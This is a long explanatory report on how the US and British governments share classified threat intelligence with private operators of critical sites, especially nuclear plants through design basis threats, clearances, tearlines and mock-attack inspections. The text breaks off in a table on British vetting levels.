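# How governments share classified threat intelligence with private operators of critical assets

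## What is classified, who may see it, and what operators need from it

Threat intelligence is assessed information about who may attack, what they can do, how they work and what they want. Governments learn much of what they know about hostile states through spying, and they classify a good part of it. Yet private companies run many of the places those states might attack, such as power grids, pipelines, telephone networks and nuclear plants. These companies decide what fences to build, whom to hire and which network traffic to block, usually without seeing what the intelligence agencies have seen. Frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are in a similar position, and anyone who copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) has the model.

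Governments share some of this knowledge with operators in several ways. A regulator describes in writing the attacker that US nuclear plants must be able to stop. Agencies grant clearances to some company staff, use classified attack signatures in filters that protect defense firms, and alert companies to intrusions under way. In electricity and banking, companies exchange threat information through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs). All of these arrangements either operate within the same secrecy rules or work around them.

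### Why the information is secret

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) is the main text on classification in the United States. An official may classify information only if the government owns or controls it, it falls into one of eight listed categories, and the official can identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably cause. The level depends on the expected damage: Confidential for "damage", Secret for "serious damage", and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage".

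One of the eight categories covers intelligence sources and methods, the people and techniques an agency uses to get information. Secrecy of this sort protects how the agency learned a fact more than the fact itself. A sentence that may look harmless and would be useful to gas companies, such as "this group plans to enter the networks of gas companies", can reveal a source if it is published. If only six people knew of the plan, the group would learn that one of them had talked or that somebody was listening to their calls. The agency would then lose the source and every later report from it.

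Other categories that affect operators include information about the vulnerabilities of infrastructure and information from foreign governments, which an ally may supply on condition that it goes no further. Officials may also classify a compilation of unclassified items if combining them reveals something new, which matters for anyone trying to assemble a full picture of an attacker from published reports. A leak does not by itself declassify information, so an official may be unable to confirm to a company what its managers have read in the newspaper.

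### Clearing a person and clearing a company

Under the White House order, a person may see classified information if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they have a need to know. The finding of eligibility is the security clearance, which covers information up to a stated level. Need to know is judged separately, case by case. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines it for government contractors as a requirement for information "essential to the fulfillment of a classified contract or program". A Secret clearance alone therefore does not entitle a utility's security chief to read Secret reports on attackers of utilities. Some reports would be off limits even with a need to know, because agencies put intelligence derived from sensitive sources under further access controls called sensitive compartmented information.

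In an emergency, an agency head may disclose classified information to people who have no clearance if lives are in immediate danger or the country's defense requires it. The agency must keep both the information and the number of recipients to a minimum, and what it discloses stays classified. This exception suits an urgent warning, such as one about an attack next week, but is of little help to an engineer designing a building for the next twenty years.

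A company in the government's contractor program needs a facility clearance as well as clearances for individual employees. A facility clearance is a government decision that the company or site is eligible for access to classified information up to a stated level. It is needed because documents require a safe, computers require approval, and managers could press the cleared staff they supervise for what they know. eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* requires the company to exist under US law and have a record of honest dealing. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official in charge of insider threats must all hold clearances. The company needs further approval to store classified material on its premises.

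The sponsorship rule may be the hardest for an operator to meet. A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. A government contracting office or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it, and the government must have a legitimate need for the access. A missile manufacturer has such a sponsor through its normal business, but a water utility or an AI developer that sells only to the public may not. Agencies can also grant access to individuals outside the contractor program, and the Department of Homeland Security runs a separate program for critical infrastructure, but eligibility under the department's program does not count as a facility clearance.

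Ownership can stop the process too. As eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* defines the problem, a company is under foreign influence if a foreign interest has the power to direct its affairs in a way that could expose classified information, even if the foreigner has never used that power. The company is then ineligible until it has put a remedy in place, and the remedy grows with the foreign stake:

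- If the foreign shareholder has no claim to a seat on the board, a board resolution shutting that shareholder out of classified matters may be enough.
- If the shareholder is entitled to a seat but does not control the company, at least one cleared US citizen must join the board as an outside director.
- An owner with effective control may have to accept a minority on the board, or hand its votes to cleared US citizens whom the government approves.

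A company that has raised money around the world must work through all this before its employees can read classified material under a facility clearance.

Even so, the system is large. *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office, counts more than 12,500 cleared facilities under the main Defense Department program, some of which hold no classified material on site. The responsible agency recorded 815 security violations in fiscal year 2025. These were lapses that could have exposed secrets, such as classified text on an ordinary computer, rather than proven thefts. They help explain why agencies hesitate to add recipients.

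### Three products that go by one name

Governments and operators both use the term "threat intelligence" to cover three products that an operator may want. These products differ in how long they stay useful and in what anyone can do with them.

A capability assumption is a stated level of attacker skill, numbers, tools, money and inside help that a defense is built to withstand. It guides decisions that are slow and expensive to reverse, such as how thick to build a wall, how to lay out a network, and how many employees can reach a sensitive system alone. The best-known example is the design basis threat (DBT), an official capability assumption that a facility's operator must by law defend against. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US civilian nuclear plants, says in *Design-basis threat (DBT)* that it covers the "type, composition, and capabilities of an adversary". A DBT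 need not mention a country or a date. It can be sensitive even when it would not expose a spy, because an attacker who read it would learn what force the defense was not built to stop.

A warning is notice that a particular attacker is interested in an operator or has already broken in. Its value depends on how specific and early it is. An operator can use it to justify a week of overtime, a search of the network or a call to the authorities, but it is little help in deciding how to build the next site.

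Indicators are technical traces of an attack, such as an internet address or a file signature, that a defender can search for. Machines can match millions of them, so they are the easiest product to share, but they lose value when attackers change them. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) ranks them by how hard they are for an attacker to change. A trivial edit to a malicious file gives it a new signature. Moving to another server takes somewhat more effort, and changing the whole method of attack takes the most. Knowledge of methods therefore stays useful longer than a list of addresses, and a full account of how a group works comes close to a capability assumption.

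Tostes, Ventura and colleagues (2023), in *Learning When to Say Goodbye*, studied records from 2018 to 2020 at a company with more than 300,000 employees. Of about 14 million indicators, only 5,789 matched anything there, roughly one in 2,400, and those were seen on an average of 2.72 separate days. For most types, about 70 percent of the matching indicators were first seen soon after their creation. The rest were first seen at an even rate over the whole period, a significant share of them only after more than a year. "Days or weeks" is therefore at best a rough guide to how long indicators stay useful, and would be a poor rule for deleting old entries.

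The study did not single out state attackers, who can move faster. *Defending Against China-Nexus Covert Networks of Compromised Devices* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes groups that route their attacks through constantly changing networks of hacked devices. Their indicators vanish as quickly as defenders find them, which the agency calls "IOC extinction." Old indicators still have one use, because a company can search its stored logs for them and discover a past break-in.

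### One invented report

Suppose an intelligence service has recruited a technician at a firm that rents servers to a foreign military unit. The technician reports that the unit has orders to get lasting access to the control networks of two gas pipeline operators before winter, one of them called Northern Gas. About a dozen people work on the task full time. They know of an unpublished flaw in one brand of remote-access equipment, are willing to wait inside a network for six months before acting, and are paying an employee of a maintenance contractor for passwords. The technician also hands over three server addresses and the signature of a file that the unit installs. The service's report contains all three products and is marked Top Secret.

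| Product | What the report yields | How long it is useful | What Northern Gas could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability assumption | A dozen skilled people, an unpublished flaw, six months' patience, one bribed insider | Years | Redesign remote access; limit what any single contractor can reach |
| Warning | This unit wants to be inside Northern Gas before winter | Months at most | Search the network now; bring in outside help |
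| Indicators | Three addresses and a file signature | Days or weeks for blocking, longer for searching old logs | Load them into filters; check past traffic |

Analysts would not rest a capability assumption on one technician. They would merge the report with many others, which helps to hide the technician. The warning offers no such protection, because it includes the name of the company and the season, which few people in the unit know. The risk from indicators falls between the two. An address does not reveal who supplied it, but if Northern Gas blocks all three servers on the same afternoon, the unit will wonder how it knew. *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an advisory from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, warns companies of a related danger, that a partial response can alert intruders to an ongoing investigation.

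Agencies usually share such a report with people who have a lower clearance, or none, by writing a tearline, a version with the source removed. The name comes from a line on the page. The part below it was safe to pass on, and the reader could tear it off. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, requires a tearline to stay consistent with the original but omit anything that would identify the source. Agencies may also omit counterintelligence information, restricted material from foreign governments and compartmented information. For Northern Gas, the tearline might read: "A state-sponsored group is seeking access to gas pipeline operators, including Northern Gas, and may exploit remote-access equipment."

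That is true but much weaker. It omits the bribed employee, which is a counterintelligence matter, and the brand of equipment, which only the team knew. Northern Gas therefore cannot tell which machine to unplug or which contractor to watch. It also lacks the information it needs to judge how far to believe the report. Under ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, the agencies' own readers get information on sources so that they can assess the sources' quality. The tearline directive partly makes up for this loss. When a raw report points to a specific target in the United States, the agency must issue an unclassified tearline and label the source "undetermined" or "potentially credible", with whatever context it can safely add. Those two labels give little help to a manager who must decide whether to switch off remote maintenance until spring.

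Agencies generally have seven days to answer a routine request for a tearline and 24 hours for an urgent one. Seven days can be most of a server address's useful life. The directive also requires tightly controlled threat reports to go out with a tearline attached, but it exempts finished assessments that draw on many kinds of sources. Recipients can still request tearlines for those assessments. A capability assumption would draw on these exempt assessments, so the requirement favors warnings over the capability assumptions that guide design.

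### Three ways across

The government can give Northern Gas's security chief a clearance. The chief can then read the report itself, including the brand, the bribe and the quality of the source, and ask questions. But the engineer who would disconnect the equipment has no clearance, and the directors who would pay to replace it may not have one either. The chief may have to give orders without explaining them, and even an order can reveal the secret to someone who thinks about it.

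A government can instead remove the secret, through a tearline or a public advisory, so that the whole company and other companies can act. This need not lose as much information as in the invented case. The NSA advisory gives the actual commands that intruders typed on telephone companies' routers and the names of the files they left behind. Anyone may share it. Some of the information was old, however. A version put online by ADGM, the Abu Dhabi financial center, includes a disclaimer that several of the listed addresses date from as early as August 2021 and may no longer be in use.

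A government body can also use the secret on the operator's behalf. It might run a filter that blocks traffic to the three addresses, protecting Northern Gas without showing it the list. Paine and colleagues describe an unclassified equivalent, a service that protects its users by refusing to look up the internet names of malicious sites, without sending them any indicators. This works well for indicators a machine can match, but it doesn't help the company decide how to lay out its network, and the company cannot easily check the quality of a list it never sees. A regulator that reads the intelligence and then issues a design basis threat is also using secrets on operators' behalf, but the operators have to meet the resulting obligation with their own guards and money.

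In practice, governments combine these methods, and officials tend to call them all "sharing". The important questions about each are which product it delivers, who receives it, and what the recipient can do with it.

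## US nuclear plants: a threat statement written by the regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has issued design basis threats for American nuclear sites since the late 1970s. Its staff read the intelligence, its commissioners decide what sort of attackers a private company must be able to stop, and plant owners are legally required to defend against them. The owners learn a good deal about these attackers, including their numbers and weapons, but do not see the intelligence reports on which the description is based.

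The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps two design basis threats (DBTs). One covers radiological sabotage, an attack that could expose the public to radiation, and applies to power reactors and the fuel plants that hold weapons-usable material. The other covers theft of that material and applies only to those fuel plants. The fullest public account of how the NRC writes DBTs is *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit of the sabotage DBT that the NRC revised in April 2003, after the attacks of September 11, 2001. GAO compared the protected drafts with the final version and interviewed three of the four commissioners who had voted on it.

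### From intelligence reports to a recommended attacker

The NRC doesn't collect intelligence. Its threat staff work from reports and secure databases that the intelligence agencies supply. NRC's *Threat Assessment*, a web page last updated in 2020, lists the FBI, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency among the staff's routine contacts. The staff send the commissioners a review of the threat environment every year (in 2003 it was twice a year). If they learn something between reviews that casts doubt on a design basis threat, they tell the commissioners at once.

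Very little of the intelligence concerns nuclear plants in particular, so the staff look at what terrorists have done elsewhere and judge whether the same could happen at an American reactor. They began developing a screening procedure for this in 1999 and used it for the 2003 revision. They first drop any weapon or tactic that the DBT already includes or that a foreign military would be more likely to use than a terrorist group. For each one that remains, they ask which groups have used it, how often, in what kind of country and against what kind of target. They distinguish countries in civil war from stable ones, because attackers would find it harder to hide and supply themselves in a stable country like the United States. They also distinguish well-guarded targets from places like the Moscow theater that Chechen rebels attacked in October 2002.

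To set the number of attackers, the staff studied the size of groups in past attacks and chose a figure within the range of most known terrorist cells. They rejected a larger figure because a bigger cell is more likely to be caught before it acts. The September 11 attacks were a difficult case because they involved nineteen hijackers in four teams, but the staff reasoned that several cells would not necessarily converge on one plant. Critics later wanted the number raised to about nineteen. The NRC responded in *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the notice that wrote the revised DBT into its regulations. The notice cited an official US report that counted four separate hijackings, while acknowledging that the FBI had counted a single act by four coordinated teams. Better intelligence would not have settled that disagreement. Officials at other agencies told GAO that they had nothing to contradict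 the NRC's number, but stressed how uncertain the size of a future attack was.

The staff worked out other traits in a similar way. They compared earlier truck bombs, including the 1995 Oklahoma City bomb, which was the largest used in the United States and equivalent to 4,800 pounds of TNT. For a bomb carried by boat, they considered how much the boats found near plants could carry and how much explosive would wreck a plant's water intake. They relied on colleagues with security backgrounds to judge how much one attacker could carry while still moving fast.

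Much of this evidence was never secret, because attacks such as truck bombings in cities are widely reported. The protected part included details such as weapons found in caches inside the United States and scenes in captured training videos. This helps explain why the NRC can share its conclusions with thousands of people at little risk to informants.

### What the industry and the commissioners changed

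The commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set the design basis threat (DBT) by majority vote, weighing both the threat and what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to fight. The DBT may therefore be smaller than the worst attack that the intelligence supports. *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, a 2014 Congressional Research Service report, quotes the NRC's description of the 2003 version as "the largest reasonable threat" that such a force should face under existing law.

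In January 2003 the staff sent a draft to plant owners, state governments, other federal agencies and the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's lobbying group. They went on analyzing intelligence while the replies came in. NEI objected to several items, often with a price attached. It put the cost of defending against one weapon at $1 million to $7 million per site, plus up to $2 million a year. It also argued that some items were typical of an "enemy of the United States", against which a 1967 rule excuses plants from defending. GAO traced what happened to each trait:

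| Trait | NEI's objection | Staff's final recommendation | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | None that GAO reports | Raise it to match most known terrorist cells | Accepted |
| Vehicle bomb | Unlikely, and some sites lack land for distant barriers | Cut from the draft to the size NEI proposed | Accepted; one commissioner wanted it larger |
| Weapons | Too costly, or typical of an enemy state | Several dropped, others kept | Two more removed |
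| Violent insider | No affordable defense | Kept | Kept, but a staff-screening program can reduce the assumed likelihood |
| Weight each attacker carries | None that GAO reports | Set by the need to move fast | Reduced |

GAO called the process "generally logical and well defined" but concluded that it created the appearance of industry influence over the threat assessment. The staff had made changes that the industry wanted even though the intelligence had not changed. NRC officials replied that the changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of what defenses were reasonable, and that no one had altered the draft solely because the industry objected. They had run the analysis and the consultation at the same time to move quickly after September 11, and had since gone back to doing one after the other.

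The evidence does not prove that the industry dictated the result. The staff kept the violent insider and one weapon over NEI's protests, and their reason for choosing the smaller bomb, that terrorists had rarely used larger ones, was a legitimate argument about the threat. But they also wrote that the larger bomb would not be "reasonable or practical" to include, which is a judgment about cost and land, when their job was to describe the attacker. GAO recommended that another office collect the industry's views. According to GAO's later record, the threat branch now gives senior managers an initial assessment before it helps gather feedback, and a different branch evaluates the feedback first.

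The commissioners themselves removed two weapons, although GAO thought strong intelligence supported including them. They gave no reason in the memorandum recording the decision. In their individual votes, one commissioner called the weapons representative of an enemy of the United States. Another accepted that their use had become more likely but asked whether private guards could reasonably defend against them. GAO asked for explicit criteria for such decisions. The NRC answered that detailed criteria could restrict the commissioners' discretion and that the voting record explained their reasons well enough.

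The Department of Energy wrote a DBT for its own sites that face a risk of radiological sabotage. It used similar intelligence on the number of attackers and on vehicle bombs, but it listed several weapons that the NRC left out, and GAO found the NRC's requirements generally less rigorous. The two agencies had access to much the same reporting, so the difference suggests how much a DBT depends on the judgment of the agency that writes it. A manager reading the NRC's list of weapons cannot tell whether one is missing because terrorists do not use it or because stopping it would cost too much.

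### A public rule and a protected guide

The NRC publishes the design basis threat in general terms in its regulations, at 10 CFR 73.1, and keeps the details in protected documents. In 2005, Congress pushed the NRC to revise the public part by passing a law that listed twelve factors to consider, including suicide attacks, cyber threats and help from several employees. The NRC received 919 comments on its proposal. The final rule, in force since April 2007, describes trained attackers who are willing to kill or be killed, may work in several teams and enter at several points, and may have an insider's help. It also covers cyber attacks and assaults combined with a vehicle or boat bomb. It excludes attacks from the air, which the NRC considers the government's job to prevent, but plants must be ready to limit the damage from large fires and explosions.

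That description alone is not detailed enough to design a wall or train a guard. The NRC's adversary characteristics documents specify the number of attackers, their weapons and ammunition, and the size of the bomb. The technical basis for these documents comes "largely from intelligence information". After a threat review, the NRC can update them without a new round of public rulemaking, provided the changes stay within the scope of the public rule. In principle, this lets the NRC revise its assumptions about attackers' capabilities as the threat changes.

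Updates have been slow. Regulatory Guide 5.69, the protected guide to applying the sabotage DBT, first appeared in 2007. According to the NRC's public notice about the revised guide, *Guidance for the Application of Radiological Sabotage Design-Basis Threat* (2022), the agency emailed a draft revision to approved readers on December 23, 2015, and took comments until March 2016. The commissioners approved their edits in November 2021, and the new version came out on March 3, 2022. It adjusted the attacker's characteristics to match rules made since 2007 and clarified points that had come up in inspections and mock attacks.

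Early in that wait, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit that has long criticized the NRC's security rules, complained that two important security guides had not changed since 2007 and 2009. Lyman (2017), in *UCS to the NRC*, blamed "unreasonable objections" from NEI and plant owners. One of the two guides was probably Regulatory Guide 5.69. The dates confirm the delay, which went on for another five years, but do not show who caused it. The staff's paper on the revision has a 2018 serial number, so about three years of the delay seem to have arisen at the Commission itself. An earlier attempt to strengthen the protected details failed in January 2009, when a staff proposal to give the attackers more capabilities lost on a 2–2 vote, according to news reports that CRS cites.

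A regulatory guide advises owners on how to comply, but they may satisfy the rule in another way. The NRC has also used binding orders when it wanted faster action. It imposed the 2003 revision by order on April 29 of that year, four years before it updated the public rule to match. It issued another order on the attacker's characteristics in March 2006.

### Who may read the details, and on what checks

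Regulatory Guide 5.69, which power plants use, contains Safeguards Information (SGI), a US category of unclassified but legally protected information about the security of nuclear facilities. Security plans and the results of mock attacks are also SGI. The Congressional Research Service describes the attacker details as classified, but the NRC is more precise in its notices, which state that the documents may contain classified information or SGI.

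Under 10 CFR 73.22, a person needs three things to read SGI: a need to know, an FBI criminal history check based on fingerprints, and a finding that they are trustworthy and reliable. That finding usually rests on a background check that covers jobs, education and personal references. The person does not need a security clearance, and the company does not have to find a government sponsor or pass the foreign ownership review that a facility clearance involves.

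Many people at a nuclear plant have to act on the design basis threat (DBT). Guards on every shift need to know what they may face. Engineers and the contractors who design the vehicle barriers need to know how large a bomb the barriers must keep away. If these details were classified, each of these people would need a clearance, and the plant would need approved rooms and computers for the documents. The NRC avoids this by protecting the DBT as Safeguards Information (SGI), separately from the classified intelligence reports behind it.

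The reports themselves stay classified. When GAO asked for the staff's threat papers, the NRC first blacked out passages that held classified information from other agencies, then asked those agencies for permission to show them, and one refused. If congressional auditors could not see all of the reasoning, a plant's security manager can't expect to either. The manager is told precisely what attacker capabilities to assume, but has to take the assumption on trust.

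SGI has its own handling burdens. Current rules require owners to store it on standalone computers and to discuss it by telephone only over NRC-approved equipment. In *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule published in June, the NRC acknowledges that it has expected people to treat SGI "more like classified information". The proposed rule would let them discuss SGI over commercial systems with encryption that meets a federal standard, and view it on networked computers that do not store it. The NRC argues that standalone computers are a particular burden for companies designing new reactors, whose engineers would like to include security from the start of the design.

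### The smaller group with clearances

Some employees of NRC-licensed companies hold security clearances. Part 25 of the NRC's regulations governs clearances for individuals, and Part 95 governs facility clearances and the protection of classified material. These rules matter mainly at sites with weapons-usable material, where staff may handle Restricted Data, the legal category for secrets about nuclear weapons and the production of their materials. The NRC also sets a more severe design basis threat for these sites than for power plants, because stolen uranium sufficient for a bomb could do far more damage than a sabotaged reactor.

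Cleared companies regulated by the NRC must currently follow both Part 95 and the government-wide manual for contractors, which sometimes conflict. The 2026 proposal would remove most of the duplication and keep only the requirements specific to the NRC. A company would have to report any suspected loss of classified information within one hour and follow up in writing within 48 hours.

Ordinary power plants also vet their staff, but this vetting determines who may move through the plant unescorted and does not entitle anyone to read intelligence reports. The screening program that the commissioners accepted as a partial answer to the threat of a violent insider includes background checks, drug testing, psychological evaluation and a yearly review by a supervisor. Since 2006, the federal Terrorist Screening Center has also reviewed the records of people with unescorted access to reactor sites,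 according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Security*.

### Security plans and mock attacks

Each owner writes a security plan for its site based on the DBT, and the NRC must approve it. The plan describes the buildings and barriers, sets a minimum number of officers for the areas that hold vital equipment, and lays out the response to each type of attack. After the 2003 revision, owners had a year to submit new plans and another six months to carry them out. The four sites GAO visited to check on this work added barriers, detection equipment and guards. According to NEI, the industry spent more than $1.2 billion on security after September 11.

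The NRC then checks the result with force-on-force inspections. A trained team with laser weapons tries to reach a target set, the smallest group of equipment that attackers would have to disable to cause a release of radiation. An inspection typically includes three such attacks over three days. The attackers may use only the numbers, explosives, weapons and tactics in the DBT, although the NRC has approved an optional harder exercise for plants that clearly win the first two attacks. Since 2005 the law has required an inspection at each plant at least every three years.

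Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, reports that mock attackers reached their goal at 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998, even though owners had strengthened security beforehand. Lyman, a critic of the NRC, puts the recent failure rate at five to ten percent of plants a year, which is a large improvement. According to CRS, the NRC held 23 inspections in 2012 and found deficiencies, most of them minor, in eleven. In one exercise the attackers destroyed or damaged a complete target set.

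The exercises are only partly realistic. At one that GAO observed, an employee on a safety walk made gestures that may have shown the guards which equipment the attackers would target that evening. At another, guards could see the attackers taking up position inside the fence. Even a flawless exercise would test only whether a plant can defeat the attacker described in the design basis threat. If the staff misjudged the number of attackers, or the commissioners removed a weapon that terrorists do use, every plant could pass and still be unprepared for a real attack.

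### Warnings between revisions

The NRC also passes on warnings. Its Information Assessment Team, a group of headquarters and regional staff, is on call around the clock and assesses every reported threat to a licensed site. The team occasionally sends selected owners threat advisories with information they should consider in running their security. The agency has agreements with the aviation regulator and with NORAD, the US-Canadian air defense command, for early warning of threats from the air.

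The NRC does not publish the advisories, so outsiders cannot judge how specific or early they are. In 2003 the commissioners affirmed the staff's assumption that an attack might come without specific advance warning, though a general warning was possible. Plants therefore have to be ready for the design basis threat (DBT) every day, and an advisory can only add to what they already do.

### Looser requirements since 2025

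In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to revise its security rules so as to reduce "unnecessary burdens" and respond to credible risks. The June 2026 proposal is the result. It would keep the DBT but change what many sites must do about it:

- The minimum of ten armed responders per plant would go, and an owner could, with the Commission's approval, rely entirely on the police or other outside forces.
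- Each guard would take part in a full mock attack once every three years, down from once a year, and plants would hold two tactical drills a year instead of four.
- Some storage sites for spent fuel, away from operating reactors, could stop defending against the DBT.
- Owners who could show that DBT attackers were unable to cause a serious release, even with no guards or operators to stop them, would be exempt from most of the physical security rule.

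The most disputed change concerns what counts as failure. Plants must currently prevent significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel. The proposal would instead require them to prevent a release of radiation above set doses. The NRC explains that some new reactors have no conventional core, and that existing plants would comply by doing what they do already. Lyman objects that attackers could then cause a meltdown as severe as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 without the NRC calling it sabotage, because the projected doses would fall within the limits. Both can be right, since existing plants could carry on as before even though the rule would demand less of them.

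The NRC expects the changes to save the industry and itself between $561 million and $1.01 billion over thirty years. The security rule was apparently still a proposal in late October 2026. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported that the first major change to reactor rules under the executive order became final at that time. That change concerned test data from government reactor projects.

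The NRC made other changes without waiting for the rule. According to Lyman, the commissioners decided in April 2026 to replace NRC-run mock attacks by 2028 with exercises that owners run and the NRC observes, an option NRC staff had not offered. Lyman considers this "legally dubious" in light of the 2005 law. The agency has also eliminated the security office it created after September 11, which housed the threat staff, according to GAO, and has cut some inspections by more than half. If owners choose the mock attackers and the scenarios, the NRC will have weaker evidence of whether a plant can meet the DBT, even if the DBT is based on good intelligence.

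### The enemy-state rule

The attackers in the DBT are terrorists. Under a separate rule, 10 CFR 50.13, plant owners need not take measures specifically to protect against attacks or sabotage by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The NRC's predecessor adopted this rule in 1967, before any DBT existed. NRC officials told GAO that it was meant to address a possible Cuban attack on a reactor in Florida. The NRC interprets it mainly to mean that private companies are not responsible for stopping attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out.

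The NRC did not apply the phrase "or other person" to al-Qaeda, although read literally it could cover the group, which would have made the DBT meaningless after 2001. In practice the rule has limited the weapons and tactics in the DBT, and NEI and at least one commissioner used it to argue for removing some of them. In 2003 the commissioners asked their lawyers for a paper on what makes an attack characteristic of an enemy state. The lawyers wrote an analysis, but not one for the commissioners to approve, and GAO found no agreed definition.

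The boundary is harder to apply to computers, because an engineer watching a network cannot easily tell whether an intruder works for a government. Plants must protect their safety and security systems against cyber attacks up to the level of the DBT. These defenses would also help against a state's hackers up to that level, but the rule does not require owners to plan for the further skill, patience and money that a state can bring. The NRC cites the DBT's "focus on threats posed by non-state actors" as a reason to relax the handling of SGI.

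The nuclear case is a good precedent for the method because it shows that a regulator can read classified reporting and give uncleared staff a usable assumption about what attackers can do. It is a weaker precedent for companies that are targets of state espionage, such as AI developers. The NRC's staff could draw on decades of publicly known attacks, whereas a successful spy leaves little public evidence, and what an agency knows about the spy's methods may come from one source it must protect. Uranium thieves must also get past the guards both to enter and to leave with the material, while a spy can copy a file over a network without passing any guards or depriving the owner of the original.

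## British nuclear sites: vetted staff and a threat document set by the state

British nuclear operators must also defend against a design basis threat (DBT), but a government ministry issues it and the regulator checks how each site uses it. The document is classified SECRET, the middle of Britain's three classification levels, so a company needs cleared staff to read it. American plants receive theirs as Safeguards Information (SGI), which is unclassified.

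### The document and its authors

For years the threat document was called the Nuclear Industries Malicious Capabilities Planning Assumptions. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates civil nuclear safety and security, used that name in the glossary of its *Security Assessment Principles for the Civil Nuclear Industry* (2022). ONR's guide for its inspectors, *Pre-employment screening and national security vetting* (2025), instead cites a "UK Design Basis Threat" (DBT), still marked SECRET. The old document had a companion on cyber attacks, and the public security case for the UK HPR1000 (2020), a Chinese reactor design then under British review, lists a paper interpreting both. ONR's later guidance refers to a single DBT, so the government may have merged the two.

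ONR's *The Threat* (2022), another guide for inspectors, gives the fullest public account of how the system works. The government produces and owns the DBT, distilling it from threat assessments by several departments and agencies, including the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, the government's main body for assessing terrorist threats. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, since broken up, was the issuing ministry in 2022.

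Officials review the design basis threat (DBT) every year and routinely revise it every three years. If they keep to that schedule, British operators get a revised version far more often than American plants, whose protected guide was not revised from 2007 to 2022. Outsiders cannot easily check whether officials keep to the schedule, because the document is secret.

Only the general content of the threat document is public. It describes the motives, intentions and capabilities of terrorist groups, other outside attackers and insiders. Sites must use it to guard against theft of material for a nuclear or radioactive device, sabotage that would release radiation, and the compromise of information or technology that would help with either. The number of attackers, their weapons and the size of any bomb are not public. The government does publish a planning scenario, the Cabinet Office's *Conventional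 attack*, in which a physical attack on a nuclear site spreads contamination beyond the site. It is meant for emergency planners, who need to know about the aftermath, and is little use for designing a site's physical defences.

### Where the operator's responsibility stops

The British DBT also divides responsibility between the operator and the state. According to ONR, it sets the level of capability "above which the government is prepared to take primary responsibility for defeating" the attacker. Operators must defeat threats at or below that level. The DBT also describes threats above it, so security managers can read about some attackers their site is not expected to stop alone. Operators write detailed scenarios for the attackers they must defeat and consider ways to limit the damage from the others. They also plan for emergencies more severe than anything in the DBT.

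The British line, as ONR describes it, depends on what attackers can do, whereas the American enemy-state rule excuses plant owners from defending against certain attackers because of who they are. The British approach is easier to apply to computer networks, where an intruder's skill is often easier to judge than their employer is to identify. But only people who have read the DBT know where the line falls, and it could leave the government responsible for defending against most of what a capable state can do.

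The British state also supplies much of the armed force. The Civil Nuclear Constabulary, a specialist armed police force, protects designated sites and has powers up to five kilometers around them, while the operators' own guards are unarmed. British officials can therefore take armed police into account when they set the threat that sites must be able to counter, although someone must still decide how many police to pay for.

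### From the threat document to an approved plan

The Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003 require every civil nuclear site to have a security plan approved by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) at all times. ONR makes use of the design basis threat (DBT) a condition of approval, although the regulations do not explicitly require operators to use it.

An operator starts by working out what an attacker could steal and which parts of the site, called vital areas, could cause a serious release of radiation if sabotaged. ONR expects stronger protection where the possible consequences are more serious, and it sets out the required outcomes in annexes that it shares only with people who need them. The operator then designs its defenses, tests them on paper against the full range of attackers in the DBT, and writes contingency plans and exercises based on the same attackers.

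Operators need the details of the threat to design their defences. Against a vehicle bomb, for example, ONR accepts either a building strong enough to withstand the blast or barriers that keep vehicles far enough away, and an engineer can choose between them only by knowing how large a bomb to assume. ONR prescribed more of the measures itself before 2017, but it now sets outcomes and leaves the design largely to the operator. It therefore has to let operators read the threat text, which a regulator that specified every barrier could keep to itself.

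Inspectors examine how the operator uses the DBT, from company policy down to the people who run the site. They check that the operator has considered the whole range of scenarios and paid enough attention to insiders, whose access gives them an advantage over outside attackers. The operator must also identify uncertainties and any optimistic assumptions in the plan. The industry's own guide, from the Nuclear Institute, a professional body, calls for reassessing the site's weaknesses when the DBT changes.

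Much of this work becomes secret too. Under ONR's classification policy, *The Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003* (2024), any passage taken from the SECRET parts of the DBT stays SECRET. The same marking applies to studies that confirm where a site's vital areas are, and to assessments that reveal exploitable weaknesses in the protection of those areas or of the most dangerous material. Less detailed security information is marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE:SNI. SNI stands for sensitive nuclear information, a legal category roughly equivalent to SGI in the United States.

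Some sites have nowhere approved to store SECRET papers. ONR still expects their staff to have access to the DBT when they need it, so the parent company may keep a copy elsewhere, or a neighboring site may hold one under a written agreement. This limits the number of copies but makes the DBT harder to consult during everyday design work.

### Vetting the staff

Regulation 9 requires each site to ensure that the staff named in its security plan are of "suitable character and integrity". In the original 2003 text, the Secretary of State had to approve each of them. The current text requires an assessment under an ONR-approved process, which can cover contractors and their employees as well as the operator's own staff. ONR is also the industry's vetting authority and decides whether to grant national security clearances. United Kingdom Security Vetting, a central government service, processes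 the applications.

| Level | What it involves | What it usually allows |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard | Checks on identity, right to work, employment history and unspent convictions | Ordinary work and less sensitive information |
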